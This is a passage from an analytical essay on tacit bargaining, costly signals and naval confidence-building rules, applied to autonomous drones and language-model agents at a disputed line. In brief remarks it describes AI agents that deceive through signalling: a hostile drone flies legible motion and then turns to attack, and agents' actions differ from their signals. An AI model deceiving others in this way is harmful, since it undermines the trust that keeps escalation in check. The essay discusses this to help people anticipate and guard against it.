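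An owner can make a shared limit more likely by proposing one first, even if nobody replies. Schelling imagines two parachutists who must find each other after landing. Before the plane failed, one happened to remark that he would head for the highest hill. The other will go there even if he hates climbing, because it is the only proposal both have heard. A's owner could likewise publish a chart with the median line marked on it. This requires no sacrifice, unlike the signals a state needs to prove its good faith, because both sides gain from having any line at all. It stops working if B's owner publishes a different chart.

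The main weakness of focal point theory is that rivals may find different outcomes obvious, or think different ones fair. Schelling found that small changes in the facts could move a focal point. He asked pairs of players with incomes of $100 and $150 to divide a $25 tax without talking, and most settled on $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most divided the tax equally. States in a territorial dispute have far more facts to choose from, including old treaties, fishing rights and the length of each coast. Schelling's players were also an informal sample with no history of fighting each other.

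James Fearon, in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), argues that expecting to meet again makes a limit easier to enforce, because cheating would sacrifice future cooperation. But it also gives the owners more reason to hold out for a better limit, because they will have to live with it for longer. If the drones will patrol the same water for twenty years, an owner may accept a good deal of risk in the first month to gain three kilometres.

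### Tacit bargaining in arms races

Arms races test the theory in cases where restraint is a matter of degree, since a state can always build a few more or fewer missiles. The political scientists George Downs and David Rocke studied this in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*. They define tacit bargaining as trying to influence a rival's policy through one's own behaviour instead of diplomatic exchanges. They distinguish it from coercion because the result depends on both sides taking part voluntarily.

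One example is Richard Garwin's 1985 proposal that the United States temporarily put half its nuclear forces out of action. It would send half its submarines to cruise in the Antarctic, pile 20 metres of earth over half its Minuteman missile silos and mothball half its bombers. It would then invite the Soviet Union to do the same within six weeks, and would make the cuts permanent if the Soviets did so. Garwin chose a round fraction and steps that would be hard to miss.

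Smaller gestures are much harder to read. In Downs and Rocke's simulation, a rival could respond to a cut in three ways. If both sides have been adding six units of arms a year and one side adds only two, a rival that reciprocates fully also adds two, a cautious one adds four, and one determined to keep building adds six. If the first state's intelligence is off by two units, it may mistake the cautious rival for the determined one and abandon a process that was working. Downs and Rocke also gave the states a bias in how they perceived each other, noting that a larger bias made tacit bargaining almost impossible and a smaller one would have been historically naive.

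*Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) lists other sources of confusion, such as a rival that misrepresents what it wants or lacks full control over its own forces. An autonomous drone makes the second problem worse, because a crossing might reflect its owner's policy or only a software fault.

### Do language models see the same focal points?

If language models choose an agent's moves, limits will depend on which options those models tend to choose. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on questions that earlier researchers had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each city had its own set of 14 multiple-choice questions. Depending on the instructions, players simply picked an answer, guessed what a partner would pick, or tried to choose the same answer as a partner. The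 models answered each question 90 times, with the options in three random orders. The score was the probability that two randomly chosen players would match, multiplied by the number of options, so choosing at random scores about 1.

The main results cover seven open models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. When simply told to pick, the models matched each other more often than people did, but their advantage shrank when the instructions mentioned a partner. They remained competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham ones because people used cultural cues, while the models tended to choose whatever was in the middle. Asking the models for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their performance to the human level or above, but asking for the most salient option made little difference.

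Longer reasoning did not improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate rationale and then chose the first option on the list, which is a poor way to coordinate with a partner who may have received the list in a different order.

The Bargaining Table, another task in the study, adds a conflict of interest. Two players sit at different positions on a 9 × 9 board scattered with disks of different values. Each player privately assigns every disk to one of the two players. If they agree about a disk, its owner gets its value. If they disagree, for example because both claim it, they each lose 20% of its value. Any division that both players choose is stable, so the rules don't determine who should get what. An obvious convention is to give each disk to the nearer player.

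Aharon and colleagues matched two GPT-oss models with the recorded choices of university students. These were the average payoffs under three kinds of instruction:

| Model | Instruction | Model's payoff | Student's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120B | None added | 28.5 | 32.0 |
| GPT-oss-120B | Be cooperative | 29.1 | 32.9 |
| GPT-oss-120B | Be greedy | 27.3 | 31.5 |
| GPT-oss-20B | None added | 28.5 | 18.8 |
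| GPT-oss-20B | Be cooperative | 29.9 | 18.1 |
| GPT-oss-20B | Be greedy | 25.3 | 15.0 |

The larger model played much like a scripted strategy that gives each disk to the nearer player, and it contested few disks. Both models earned less when told to be greedy than when told to be cooperative, and so did their partners. Without added instructions, the smaller model earned as much as the larger one, but the students paired with it earned 13 points less, which an owner who looked only at its own agent's score would have missed.

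This is somewhat encouraging for the drones, but the students weren't enemies, they were playing for points, and both players saw the same board. The study also includes a simple proof that if two players rank the possible outcomes differently, there may be no focal point that suits both.

### Conventions that fail with strangers

Models from the same family coordinated substantially better than a mixed group. Agents that learn by self-play (practising against copies of themselves) are an extreme case, because they develop conventions that work perfectly within the family but are useless with agents outside it.

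Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, where zero-shot coordination means cooperating with a partner one has never met. Two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. A pair that trains together might settle on the fourth lever and score 1 every time, while another pair settles on the seventh. If an agent from the first pair then plays with an agent from the second, they score nothing.

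Other-Play changes the training by randomly relabeling the interchangeable parts of the game for one of the two players, so "the fourth lever" no longer means the same thing to both. Players who choose among the nine identical levers now match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. The odd lever always scores 0.9, so the agents learn to choose it. The people who went to the only house on Schelling's map used the same reasoning.

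The researchers also tried Other-Play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a few hints. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored about 24 out of 25 with their usual partners, but less than 3 with agents from separate runs of the same training. Other-Play raised the score between agents from separate runs to about 15.

The method works only if the designer knows which parts of the game are interchangeable and the stranger has learned in a compatible way. It also fails when no option stands out. If A and B approach head-on over open water, turning left and turning right are mirror images, so the method can't favour either and the owners need a rule from outside the encounter.

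In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe, writing their moves in secret and revealing them together. Players of the no-press version can't exchange messages, so they can signal only through moves, such as leaving a border undefended or supporting a neighbour's attack. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained entirely by self-play. DORA became better than the best humans in a two-player variant. In the seven-player game, it did poorly among agents that had learned from human games, and its strategy was incompatible with theirs.

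In the two-player variant, one player's gain is the other's loss, and an agent can learn a strategy that is safe against any opponent by playing itself. With seven players, success depends on whom the others trust and whom they attack, and those habits can vary between groups. DORA had learned the habits of a group of its own copies.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a later agent, Diplodocus, which combined self-play with a penalty for straying too far from a model of how people play. Two versions of it ranked first and third in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Both had higher average scores than every person who played more than two games. But the approach depends on records of how the strangers behave. Diplomacy websites had tens of thousands of human games to learn from,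 but A's owner may have no record of how B's software behaves at the line.

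## Making restraint credible through action

Both drones can stop at a median line, but a hostile drone can also stop there, wait for the other side to relax and then attack. A learns about B's intentions from seeing B turn back at the line only if a hostile B would have been less likely to do so. A radio message announcing peaceful intentions usually fails this test because it is cheap talk. A costly signal is an act that a hostile agent would lose too much by imitating.

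### When withdrawal is informative

Suppose B can withdraw 10 km from the line for the rest of its patrol. If B is peaceful, its owner loses 2 in fuel and patrol time but gains 5 from reassuring A, because A will then hold its fire. If B is hostile, its owner loses 9, because B gives up the position it needs for a surprise attack, and gains only 7 from deceiving A. Withdrawing therefore yields a net gain of 3 if B is peaceful and a net loss of 2 if it is hostile, so only a peaceful B withdraws.

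An act separates peaceful agents from hostile ones when two conditions hold:

- cost to a peaceful agent < value to it of reassuring the other side
- cost to a hostile agent > its gain from deceiving the other side

The first condition gives peaceful agents a reason to perform the act, and the second gives hostile agents a reason not to. If A's owner knows that both hold, A can treat a drone that withdraws as peaceful, however suspicious A was before. If the drone stays, A will treat it as hostile, which is a mistake if B is peaceful and its owner didn't think to program a withdrawal.

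Now suppose B is so fast that it can return before A reacts. A hostile B no longer gives up its chance to attack, so withdrawing lowers its payoff by only 2, the same amount as for a peaceful B. Both types do better by withdrawing, so both withdraw. If A thought there was a 5% chance that B was hostile, it should still think so afterwards.

A longer withdrawal doesn't make restraint credible if hostile drones are fast. Suppose the disadvantage of withdrawing grows in proportion to distance. A slow hostile drone would withdraw at most about 8 km to deceive A, while a peaceful one would withdraw up to 25 km to reassure it, so a withdrawal between those distances would show that a drone is peaceful. But a fast hostile drone would withdraw up to 35 km, so there is no distance that only a peaceful drone would accept.

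### Building trust with smaller stakes

Withdrawal is fairly safe for B, but other forms of restraint, such as holding fire at close range, leave an agent open to attack. Sceptics argue that this risk makes reassurance nearly impossible, because a signal will be either too dangerous for a frightened peaceful state to send or so safe that a hostile state will send it too. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and later work, the political scientist Andrew Kydd found that reassurance can still succeed if trustworthy states are willing to take more risk for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones.

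*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes a game in which two players meet twice, and the stakes can differ between the meetings. Each player knows whether it is peaceful or hostile, but not which the other is. At full stakes, a peaceful player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it exploits the other. For a hostile player, these two payoffs are reversed. Either type gets 0 if both defect and −1 if the other exploits it.

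Suppose each player thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is peaceful. The table shows a player's expected total over both meetings, assuming that cooperating in the first would convince the other player that it was peaceful.

| Stakes in first meeting | Peaceful, cooperates first | Peaceful, defects first | Hostile, cooperates first | Hostile, defects first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of full | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
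| 50% of full | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 100% of full | 0.00 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.40 |

At half stakes, for example, a peaceful player that cooperates has a 20% chance of earning 1 now and 2 later, and an 80% chance of losing 0.5, for an average gain of 0.2. A peaceful player does better by cooperating and a hostile one by defecting, so the first move reveals the player's type. At 10% stakes, a hostile player would also cooperate, to set up a bigger betrayal in the second meeting. At full stakes, cooperating is too risky even for a peaceful player.

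If t is the initial chance that the other player is peaceful, and t is below one half, these payoffs make the first move fully revealing when the first stakes are between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t) of the second. Kydd's reply to the sceptics is that some suitable level always exists. But the range shrinks quickly, from 40–67% when t is 20% to 20–25% when t is 10%. An owner who doesn't know exactly how much the other side distrusts it could easily set the first stakes too high or too low.

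The model also has an outcome in which everyone defects in both meetings, whatever the stakes. Kydd sets it aside because players who trust each other enough would choose the better outcome. That choice is harder to assume with machines, because if nobody programmed A to treat withdrawal as a signal, B has no reason to withdraw. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* is more pessimistic about states, but Yoder and Haynes point out that its model allows only cheap talk.

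Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model in a laboratory. As the model predicts, peaceful players identified each other best at intermediate stakes. But they cooperated much less than predicted, and low initial trust made cooperation harder even when the stakes were suitable. Even the most credible signals left players quite uncertain. Software could follow the model more faithfully than the players did, but a suspicious owner can still set its initial trust low.

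Kydd applied his theory to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced in December 1988 that he would cut 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A government planning to invade Western Europe would have found those divisions hard to give up.

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a more practical procedure, graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a small conciliatory step and takes it without waiting for an agreement. If the other side reciprocates, the next step is larger, as Peace Magazine's *Escalation or Reconciliation* explains. President Kennedy knew Osgood's book when he began his initiative towards the Soviet Union in 1963, according to the Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today*. That June he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere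 as long as other states did not, and a treaty banning such tests followed within two months. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the previous autumn, so it is hard to say how much Osgood's method contributed.

Announcing a small step in advance makes it easier to notice and interpret. At the disputed line, A's owner would have to make the announcement before the drones took off. The owner could declare that A will patrol 1 km behind the line this week and, if B does the same, 2 km behind it next week. Going by Kydd's model, though, such a small first step has a weakness, because a hostile B might match it.

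Rewarding every cooperative step can also make cooperation less informative. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* describes a tension between getting cooperation now and building trust over time. In the withdrawal example, if A rewarded withdrawal so generously that deceiving it was worth 10 instead of 7, a hostile B would withdraw too, even though it would lose 9 by doing so. The line would be quieter, but A could no longer tell whether B had withdrawn in good faith or to deceive it.

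### Paying in advance or risking a penalty

Fearon (1997) distinguished two kinds of costly signal in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*. A leader can sink costs by spending resources in advance, for example by mobilising troops. A leader can also tie their own hands by making a commitment they would suffer for breaking, perhaps because voters would punish them.

Sunk costs can help a state show that it will fight, because the state that cares more about the dispute will usually spend more. They are less useful for showing restraint. Suppose B's owner could try to reassure A by wasting fuel worth 6 where A can see it. A peaceful owner wouldn't do this, because reassurance is worth only 5 to it, but a hostile owner would, because deception is worth 7. When deception is worth more than reassurance, a hostile owner will accept any cost that a peaceful owner would, so a cost that is the same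 for both can't show that an owner is peaceful.

Tied hands work better for restraint because the penalty falls mainly on an owner that breaks its word. B's owner could promise that its drones won't cross the median line, and give a neutral state a deposit of 20 that it loses if one does. If accidents cause a crossing 5% of the time, a peaceful owner expects to lose 1, while an owner planning an attack expects to lose all 20. But if jamming and wind raise the accident rate to 30%, the peaceful owner expects to lose 6 and won't make the promise. Public opinion is a less dependable penalty than a deposit, since voters may not mind a broken promise to an enemy, and the owner can blame the crossing on a software fault.

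Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two more types, instalment costs, which the sender incurs over time, and reducible costs, which it can partly recover later. In his experiments, all four types could make a signal more credible when costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low.

### Equipment that limits an attack

An owner can also limit its ability to attack through the equipment it chooses. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of America's, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Each could still defend its home waters, but attacking the other became harder. For B, the equivalent might be a fuel tank too small to reach A's coast. This would reduce a peaceful owner's patrol time but prevent a hostile owner from attacking at all, so it would be credible evidence of restraint if A's owner could verify the tank's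 size. Some features of uncrewed craft are easier to verify than others.

Jervis thought a visible difference between defensive and offensive equipment would help peaceful states recognise each other and also give them warning of an attack, because an aggressor would first have to acquire offensive weapons. But a defensive purchase doesn't prove peaceful intentions, since aggressors need defences too. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that the countries of Central Europe would change their policies once Germany had fortified its western border, because France could no longer enter Germany to help them. Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973 depended on anti-aircraft weapons that covered the battlefield. A short-range drone could likewise protect other drones that attack.

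Peaceful states sometimes want offensive weapons too, for instance to retake lost territory or defend a distant ally. *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, an article in *International Security*, argues that scholars who expect states to reveal their motives through military posture have not fully explained what limits states' ability to do so.

### Movement that shows where a drone is going

B could also make its intentions clear through the way it flies. Roboticists distinguish between predictable motion, which is what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible motion, which lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out early. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) defined both mathematically and found that they can conflict. For a robot reaching for the right-hand of two objects, the predictable path is fairly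 direct, while the legible path swings further to the right than it needs to. Robohub's *Planning robot motions that humans can relate to* compares this to the exaggeration in Disney animation.

The earlier detour formula for inferring B's destination shows how much B can gain this way. Suppose a weather buoy and a firing position both lie 10 km ahead of B, the buoy 3 km to the right and the firing position 3 km to the left. A initially considers both destinations equally likely, and β is 1 per kilometre. If B flies straight towards the buoy, A's estimate of the probability that B is heading there reaches 73% after 4 km. If B first flies 4 km at 45° to the right, the estimate reaches 89%, and the whole trip is only about 700 m longer.

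B also has to consider what A can see. *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa) notes that earlier methods assumed an observer who could see everything, whereas real observers have a particular viewpoint. If A's camera judges distance poorly, B should exaggerate its movement across A's field of view instead of towards or away from A.

These methods were designed for people working with robots. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015), joint physical tasks went more smoothly with legible motion than with predictable motion. The people in such tasks had no reason to suspect the robot of misleading them, but an adversary does. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extends the same mathematics to deception.

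A hostile B can fly the same curve for 700 m and then turn to attack. After 4 km, the exaggerated route leaves it 9.2 km from the firing position, compared with 7.4 km on the direct route. If B is slow or short of fuel, the extra 1.8 km might ruin an attack, so flying the curve would be evidence that B is peaceful. A fast drone can easily make up the distance, so its curve is almost no evidence of intent. Legible motion can still prevent inadvertent escalation between two peaceful drones, as long as A doesn't relax its precautions because of it.

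### What changes when nobody is on board

Kydd's model assumes that a player who is peaceful in the first meeting is still peaceful in the second, but B's owner can change B's software between patrols without anyone outside noticing. Even if B has turned back at the line for 20 weeks, it may be running different software today. A therefore has to judge B's owner more than B itself. Hardware limits are more durable evidence, because fitting a larger fuel tank takes longer than loading new software. Agents built on language models are also harder to judge because their actions can differ from their signals.

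Fixed software can also be an advantage. A jammed drone can't receive a new order to attack, so if its owner could prove which rules it had loaded, the owner would be committed to those rules until the drone landed.

Putting an expendable drone at risk is a weak signal. A captain who steers a ship into the range of another ship's guns risks the crew, and a captain planning an attack might avoid that risk. An expendable drone such as B risks little by flying slowly past A's gun, whether or not B is hostile. Military officers seem to recognise that risking a crew sends a stronger signal. In wargames described in Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019), some participants chose a crewed bomber over a similar uncrewed one because it showed "skin in the game", and many teams asked to send both. They wanted to show resolve, but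 risking only a drone is also a weak way for a state to show trust.

A government that loses only a machine is under less pressure to retaliate, which may also make restraint easier after something has gone wrong.

### How officers respond to losing a drone

Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Game of Drones*, tested this in wargames with 28 people who had military experience, held at MIT Lincoln Labs and Harvard in autumn 2017. The participants formed seven teams, each acting as an American military planning cell. In the scenario, the fictional state of Katunia shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally, and each team had 30 minutes to plan a response. Four randomly chosen teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, while the other three learned that it was crewed and that all four people on board had died.

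In *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022), none of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, while all three teams that lost a crewed aircraft did. The drone teams proposed measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force. They joked about the loss, and one participant said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." But several participants worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks, and one team threatened to use force next time.

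The crewed-aircraft teams spoke more angrily, but mostly discussed how to prevent another attack and protect America's reputation. They also tried to limit escalation. One team chose to hit a single missile site, and another chose aircraft hangars, where it expected few casualties.

Seven games are too few for firm conclusions, but if three of the teams would have recommended strikes whichever aircraft they lost, random assignment would have given all three the crewed aircraft only 1 time in 35. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued, so the difference doesn't depend entirely on a death.

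Real incidents fit this pattern. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. After Iran shot down a $130 million American drone in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack, and President Trump stressed that nobody had been on board. These cases differ in more than whether the aircraft had a crew. Lin-Greenberg also expects tolerance to run out if a state keeps losing drones. All the participants in his wargames were American, and no opposing team responded to their moves.

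Milder retaliation can also encourage more confrontations. *Remote Controlled Restraint* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019) reports that in another part of the experiment, six of the seven teams sent only a drone on a reconnaissance mission, and the seventh sent a drone and a crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg sees a moral hazard, because leaders who think of drones as cheap may use them more often, according to *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, an MIT News article on his 2025 book. If drones tripled the number of confrontations and halved the chance that each one escalated, there would be 50% more escalations. Lin-Greenberg also considers it an open question what will happen as drones become more autonomous. His teams were people deciding how to respond to a loss, whereas A may have to respond within seconds, using rules its owner wrote beforehand.

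The teams also gave drones less benefit of the doubt than crewed aircraft. In a third scenario, an attack aircraft had crossed the border and ignored radio calls, and was 30 minutes from an airbase used by Americans. The three teams facing a crewed jet looked for innocent explanations, such as a lost pilot, a defector or a broken radio. They planned to intercept the jet and escort it away, and two would have fired warning shots before considering more force. The four teams facing a drone were quicker to assume it was hostile and more willing to shoot it down. One skipped warning shots because there was no pilot on board to see them. Each skipped step removes a chance for a peaceful drone to turn back. B's owner could restore the warning shot by programming B to leave when it detects one and telling A's owner in advance that it will.

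## Rules for encounters at sea, and their extension to uncrewed craft

A warning shot turns B back only if B's software has a rule for responding to one, so the owners have to agree on what a warning shot means before the drones take off. The American and Soviet navies began settling questions like this in 1972, when they agreed how their ships and aircraft would behave near each other. Such agreements are called confidence-building measures, and they lower the risk of conflict without limiting anyone's arsenal.

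### How a rule changes what an act means

In the earlier estimate, the chance that B was hostile was 84% after a close approach and a radar lock. A held its fire because attacking made sense only above 91%.

Suppose both owners now agree that their drones will never lock on during a patrol. If peaceful owners keep the agreement, a harmless drone will lock on only through a fault, perhaps 0.2% of the time instead of 2%. Out of 1,000 encounters, 20 hostile drones and about 0.4 harmless ones would come close and lock on. The chance that such a drone is hostile rises to 98%, so A fires.

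The rule leaves A's owner better off on the owner's own scale, which counts wrongly attacking as ten times as bad as wrongly holding fire. Without the rule, A always held fire and suffered 20 attacks per 1,000 encounters, for a loss of 20. With the rule, A's only mistake is to shoot down a harmless drone about once in 2,600 encounters, assuming that A's shots stop the attackers. This reduces the loss to about 4 per 1,000 encounters.

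But a radar fault is now much more dangerous for a peaceful B, because A would previously have let it go. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report on uncrewed craft in the Pacific, similarly warns that in a crisis, one side may treat the other's violation as justification for escalating. The owners therefore also need to agree on a milder response to a breach than shooting.

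Keeping to the rule doesn't prove good intentions either, since a hostile drone can also leave its radar off until it is ready to fire.

### The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

During the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed each other closely and sometimes bumped each other on purpose. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber flew low past the aircraft carrier USS Essex several times in the Norwegian Sea, then crashed on the next pass, killing its entire crew. The United States had proposed talks two months earlier, but the Soviet Union didn't accept until November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. John Warner, the US Navy secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA) at the Moscow summit of May 1972.

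INCSEA requires ships operating close together to stay well clear of each other. A ship watching another must keep far enough away to avoid a collision. Ships must also stay out of the way of the other side's formations, and of vessels that can't easily turn because they are launching aircraft or refuelling.

Both sides also agreed not to simulate attacks. *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) lists aiming guns, missile launchers and torpedo tubes at the other side among the forbidden acts. A mock attack looks like a real one until the last moment, so the other crew has to decide whether to fire before it can know whether the attack is real. Aircraft may not perform aerobatics over the other side's ships or drop dangerous objects near them.

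When ships are in sight of each other, they must use recognised signals to show what they are doing. The two navies developed special signals, including one for a ship towing survey equipment, because another captain might otherwise wonder why that ship refused to give way. For actions that could endanger ships or aircraft, such as a missile test, the side planning them must normally give three to five days' notice.

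Under the agreement, each navy sends complaints about incidents to the other through the naval attachés in the two capitals, and delegations meet once a year to review the incidents. The first meeting led to a 1973 protocol that extended the ban on simulated attacks to non-military ships.

INCSEA sets no distance for "well clear". The U.S. Naval Institute reported that the chairman of the Russian parliament's defence committee, a former commander of the Black Sea Fleet, complained in 2016 that the agreement set no distances for an approach. Naval officers can fill this gap with their training and their sense of what another captain would find alarming, but a drone's owner has to choose a number. If A's owner chooses 2 km and B's owner chooses 500 metres, B can keep to its owner's limit and still break the rule as A applies it.

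This is easier to fix than the earlier problem of finding a limit without talking. Owners who can negotiate before the patrol don't need an obvious line like a river, because they can write down any number they both accept.

### Signals for when the radio fails

In June 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a second agreement. Admiral Crowe, who had reviewed the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 the year before, signed for the United States. The *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (United Nations, 1990) covers four activities by forces near each other in peacetime: straying into the other side's territory, using lasers that could cause harm, hampering the other side in areas that both have marked for special caution, and interfering with the other side's command networks.

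An annex sets the radio frequencies that ships, aircraft and ground units should use to reach each other, such as 121.5 MHz between aircraft. Crews who can't make contact or can't make themselves understood must fall back on set phrases and visual signals. Between aircraft, these include the international interception signals. An interceptor rocks its wings from slightly above and ahead of the other aircraft to tell it to follow, and the other pilot rocks back to agree. The annex adds its own signals and lists how the receiving side should respond. For example, a crew warned about a dangerous laser should investigate and, if appropriate, switch it off.

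Wing-rocking would suit A and B quite well, since both have cameras and software can recognise the movement. The reply matters as much as the signal, because it lets A know that B has understood before A has to decide anything else.

The agreement also addresses two of the drones' other problems. If one side detects interference with its command network, such as jamming, and suspects the other side, it may say so. A side that finds it is causing the interference must act quickly to stop it. If wind is pushing an aircraft across a border, its crew must keep trying to contact the other side, which then gives instructions. The crew must leave or go to a place the other side designates. But these procedures depend on people noticing the problem and reporting it. A could show a light when its command link fails, but both owners would have had to think of that beforehand.

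In 2014 Western Pacific navies, including those of the United States and China, adopted a broader arrangement, the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES). Hudson Institute's *Reducing Russia-NATO Tensions* explains that they wanted to lower the risk of incidents in the South China Sea that might lead to unintended use of force. CUES gives ships that meet unexpectedly common signals and radio procedures, and advises commanders against aiming weapons or fire-control radar at each other. Rivals could accept the code more easily because it is voluntary, but they are also freer to ignore it.

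### Did the rules reduce incidents?

*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) reports that incidents between the American and Soviet navies fell from about 100 a year to 40 within two years of INCSEA. In a 1985 study, Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement a quiet success for arms control. According to CNAS, his study found that collisions and near-collisions became rarer and less serious but didn't stop.

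The rules may not have caused the fall in incidents. The two governments signed INCSEA at the height of détente, a period of better relations in which they also agreed to limit nuclear missiles. *The Pro and Contra of an Incidents at Sea Agreement for Cyberspace* (Bahney, Reiber and colleagues, 2021) points out that American requests for talks went unanswered through 1968 and that progress came only once relations had improved. Leaders who wanted better relations might have told their captains to behave more carefully even without an agreement. The navies had also been shadowing each other for a decade by then, so crews may have learned what to expect.

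The Yom Kippur War of October 1973 put the agreement under more strain. The two countries backed opposite sides and sent nearly 150 warships to the eastern Mediterranean, but there were no serious incidents between them. Détente was still under way, so it isn't clear from this case how much of the restraint came from the rules and how much from better relations.

The early 1980s are a more useful case because relations had collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The naval historian Winkler writes in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that the United States sent the USS Harlan County to watch Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea in April 1980. The Americans counted six violations of the agreement in eight days, and two more incidents followed. The US Navy considered postponing the annual review in protest, but a legal adviser objected that the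 review was the place to seek redress for violations. The delegation went to Moscow but declined the more lavish social events.

In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and the Soviet navy then harassed American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the INCSEA procedure. According to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016), the commander of the US Pacific Fleet later recalled telling the Soviets to "cut it out" and said they did.

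Both sides made concessions. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that some kinds of Soviet harassment had stopped after the Americans raised them at the annual meetings. The Americans had changed how their fighters joined up with approaching Soviet bombers. In 1985 Lehman said incidents were still far below the level of the 1960s.

This is fairly good evidence that the agreement did something beyond reflecting détente. In 1983 the two governments were barely talking to each other, but their navies had a list of forbidden acts and a routine way to complain about violations. However, most of the testimony comes from officers and officials who ran the agreement and had reason to think well of it. The counts also don't show how often the two navies met, so nobody can calculate the risk per meeting from them.

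Both navies also had a reason to comply that had little to do with trust. A collision can sink either ship and kill people on both, so neither captain gains much from one. A close pass is therefore more like the stag hunt than the prisoner's dilemma.

### Two ships bumped in the Black Sea

In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones, the Yorktown and the Caron, off Crimea. The American ships had entered waters the Soviet Union claimed as its territorial sea. The United States held that warships had a right of peaceful passage there, but the Soviet Union denied that these ships did.

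INCSEA applies on and over the high seas, so the dispute over the bumping was partly about whether its rules applied there. The two governments settled the underlying question in 1989 by publishing a shared interpretation of the right of passage. A and B patrol a strip that both owners claim, where an agreement limited to international waters would be least useful. Their owners would need rules that apply in the strip regardless of who owns it, with a clause saying that following the rules concedes nothing about who owns the strip.

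The incident also shows that an agreement can do little when a government decides to use force. CNAS gives a more serious example from the Himalayas, where several agreements between India and China to reduce tension along their border didn't prevent deadly clashes from 2020 onward. But the troops fought with fists and clubs instead of guns, so the agreements may have kept the death toll down. The troops' restraint resembles the tacit limits of the Korean War.

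### What fails when nobody is aboard

On 14 March 2023, Russian fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper drone in international airspace over the Black Sea. They dumped fuel and flew in front of the drone, and one of them hit it, after which it crashed into the sea. Russia denied any contact.

In *Uncrewed but Confident*, Shugart (2024) observes that these actions would have violated INCSEA if the aircraft had been crewed. INCSEA defines an aircraft as a manned craft, which excluded nothing important in 1972. The 1989 agreement defines aircraft more broadly, to include any military aircraft, but flying dangerously close is not one of the four activities it addresses unless it happens in an area that both sides have marked for special caution.

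A wider definition in INCSEA would have given the United States clearer grounds for complaint, but it probably wouldn't have saved the drone. The fighters approached it deliberately, and CNAS thinks confidence-building measures would not have prevented the interception, because a state that wants to break an agreement can do so.

Other rules have gaps that matter more for peaceful states. In Shugart's reading, a 2014 memorandum between the United States and China on safe encounters appears to exclude uncrewed warships, and so does CUES. This is probably because the law of the sea defines a warship partly by its crew. The memorandum warns commanders not to shine lights at the other side's bridge or lasers at its personnel. It has no equivalent for machines, such as a rule against blinding a drone's camera or jamming its control link, although either could cause the collision the rules are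 meant to prevent.

The memorandum also says that neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels without consent. It is doubtful whether this protects uncrewed vessels. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship took an American underwater drone from the sea off the Philippines, and China returned it five days later.

Even the ordinary traffic rules are written for crewed vessels. The international regulations for preventing collisions require every vessel to keep a proper lookout by sight and hearing. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* lists round-the-clock lookouts among the precautions that an uncrewed vessel by definition can't take. Whether that's true depends on how regulators interpret the rule, since a camera and a microphone might keep a better lookout than a tired sailor.

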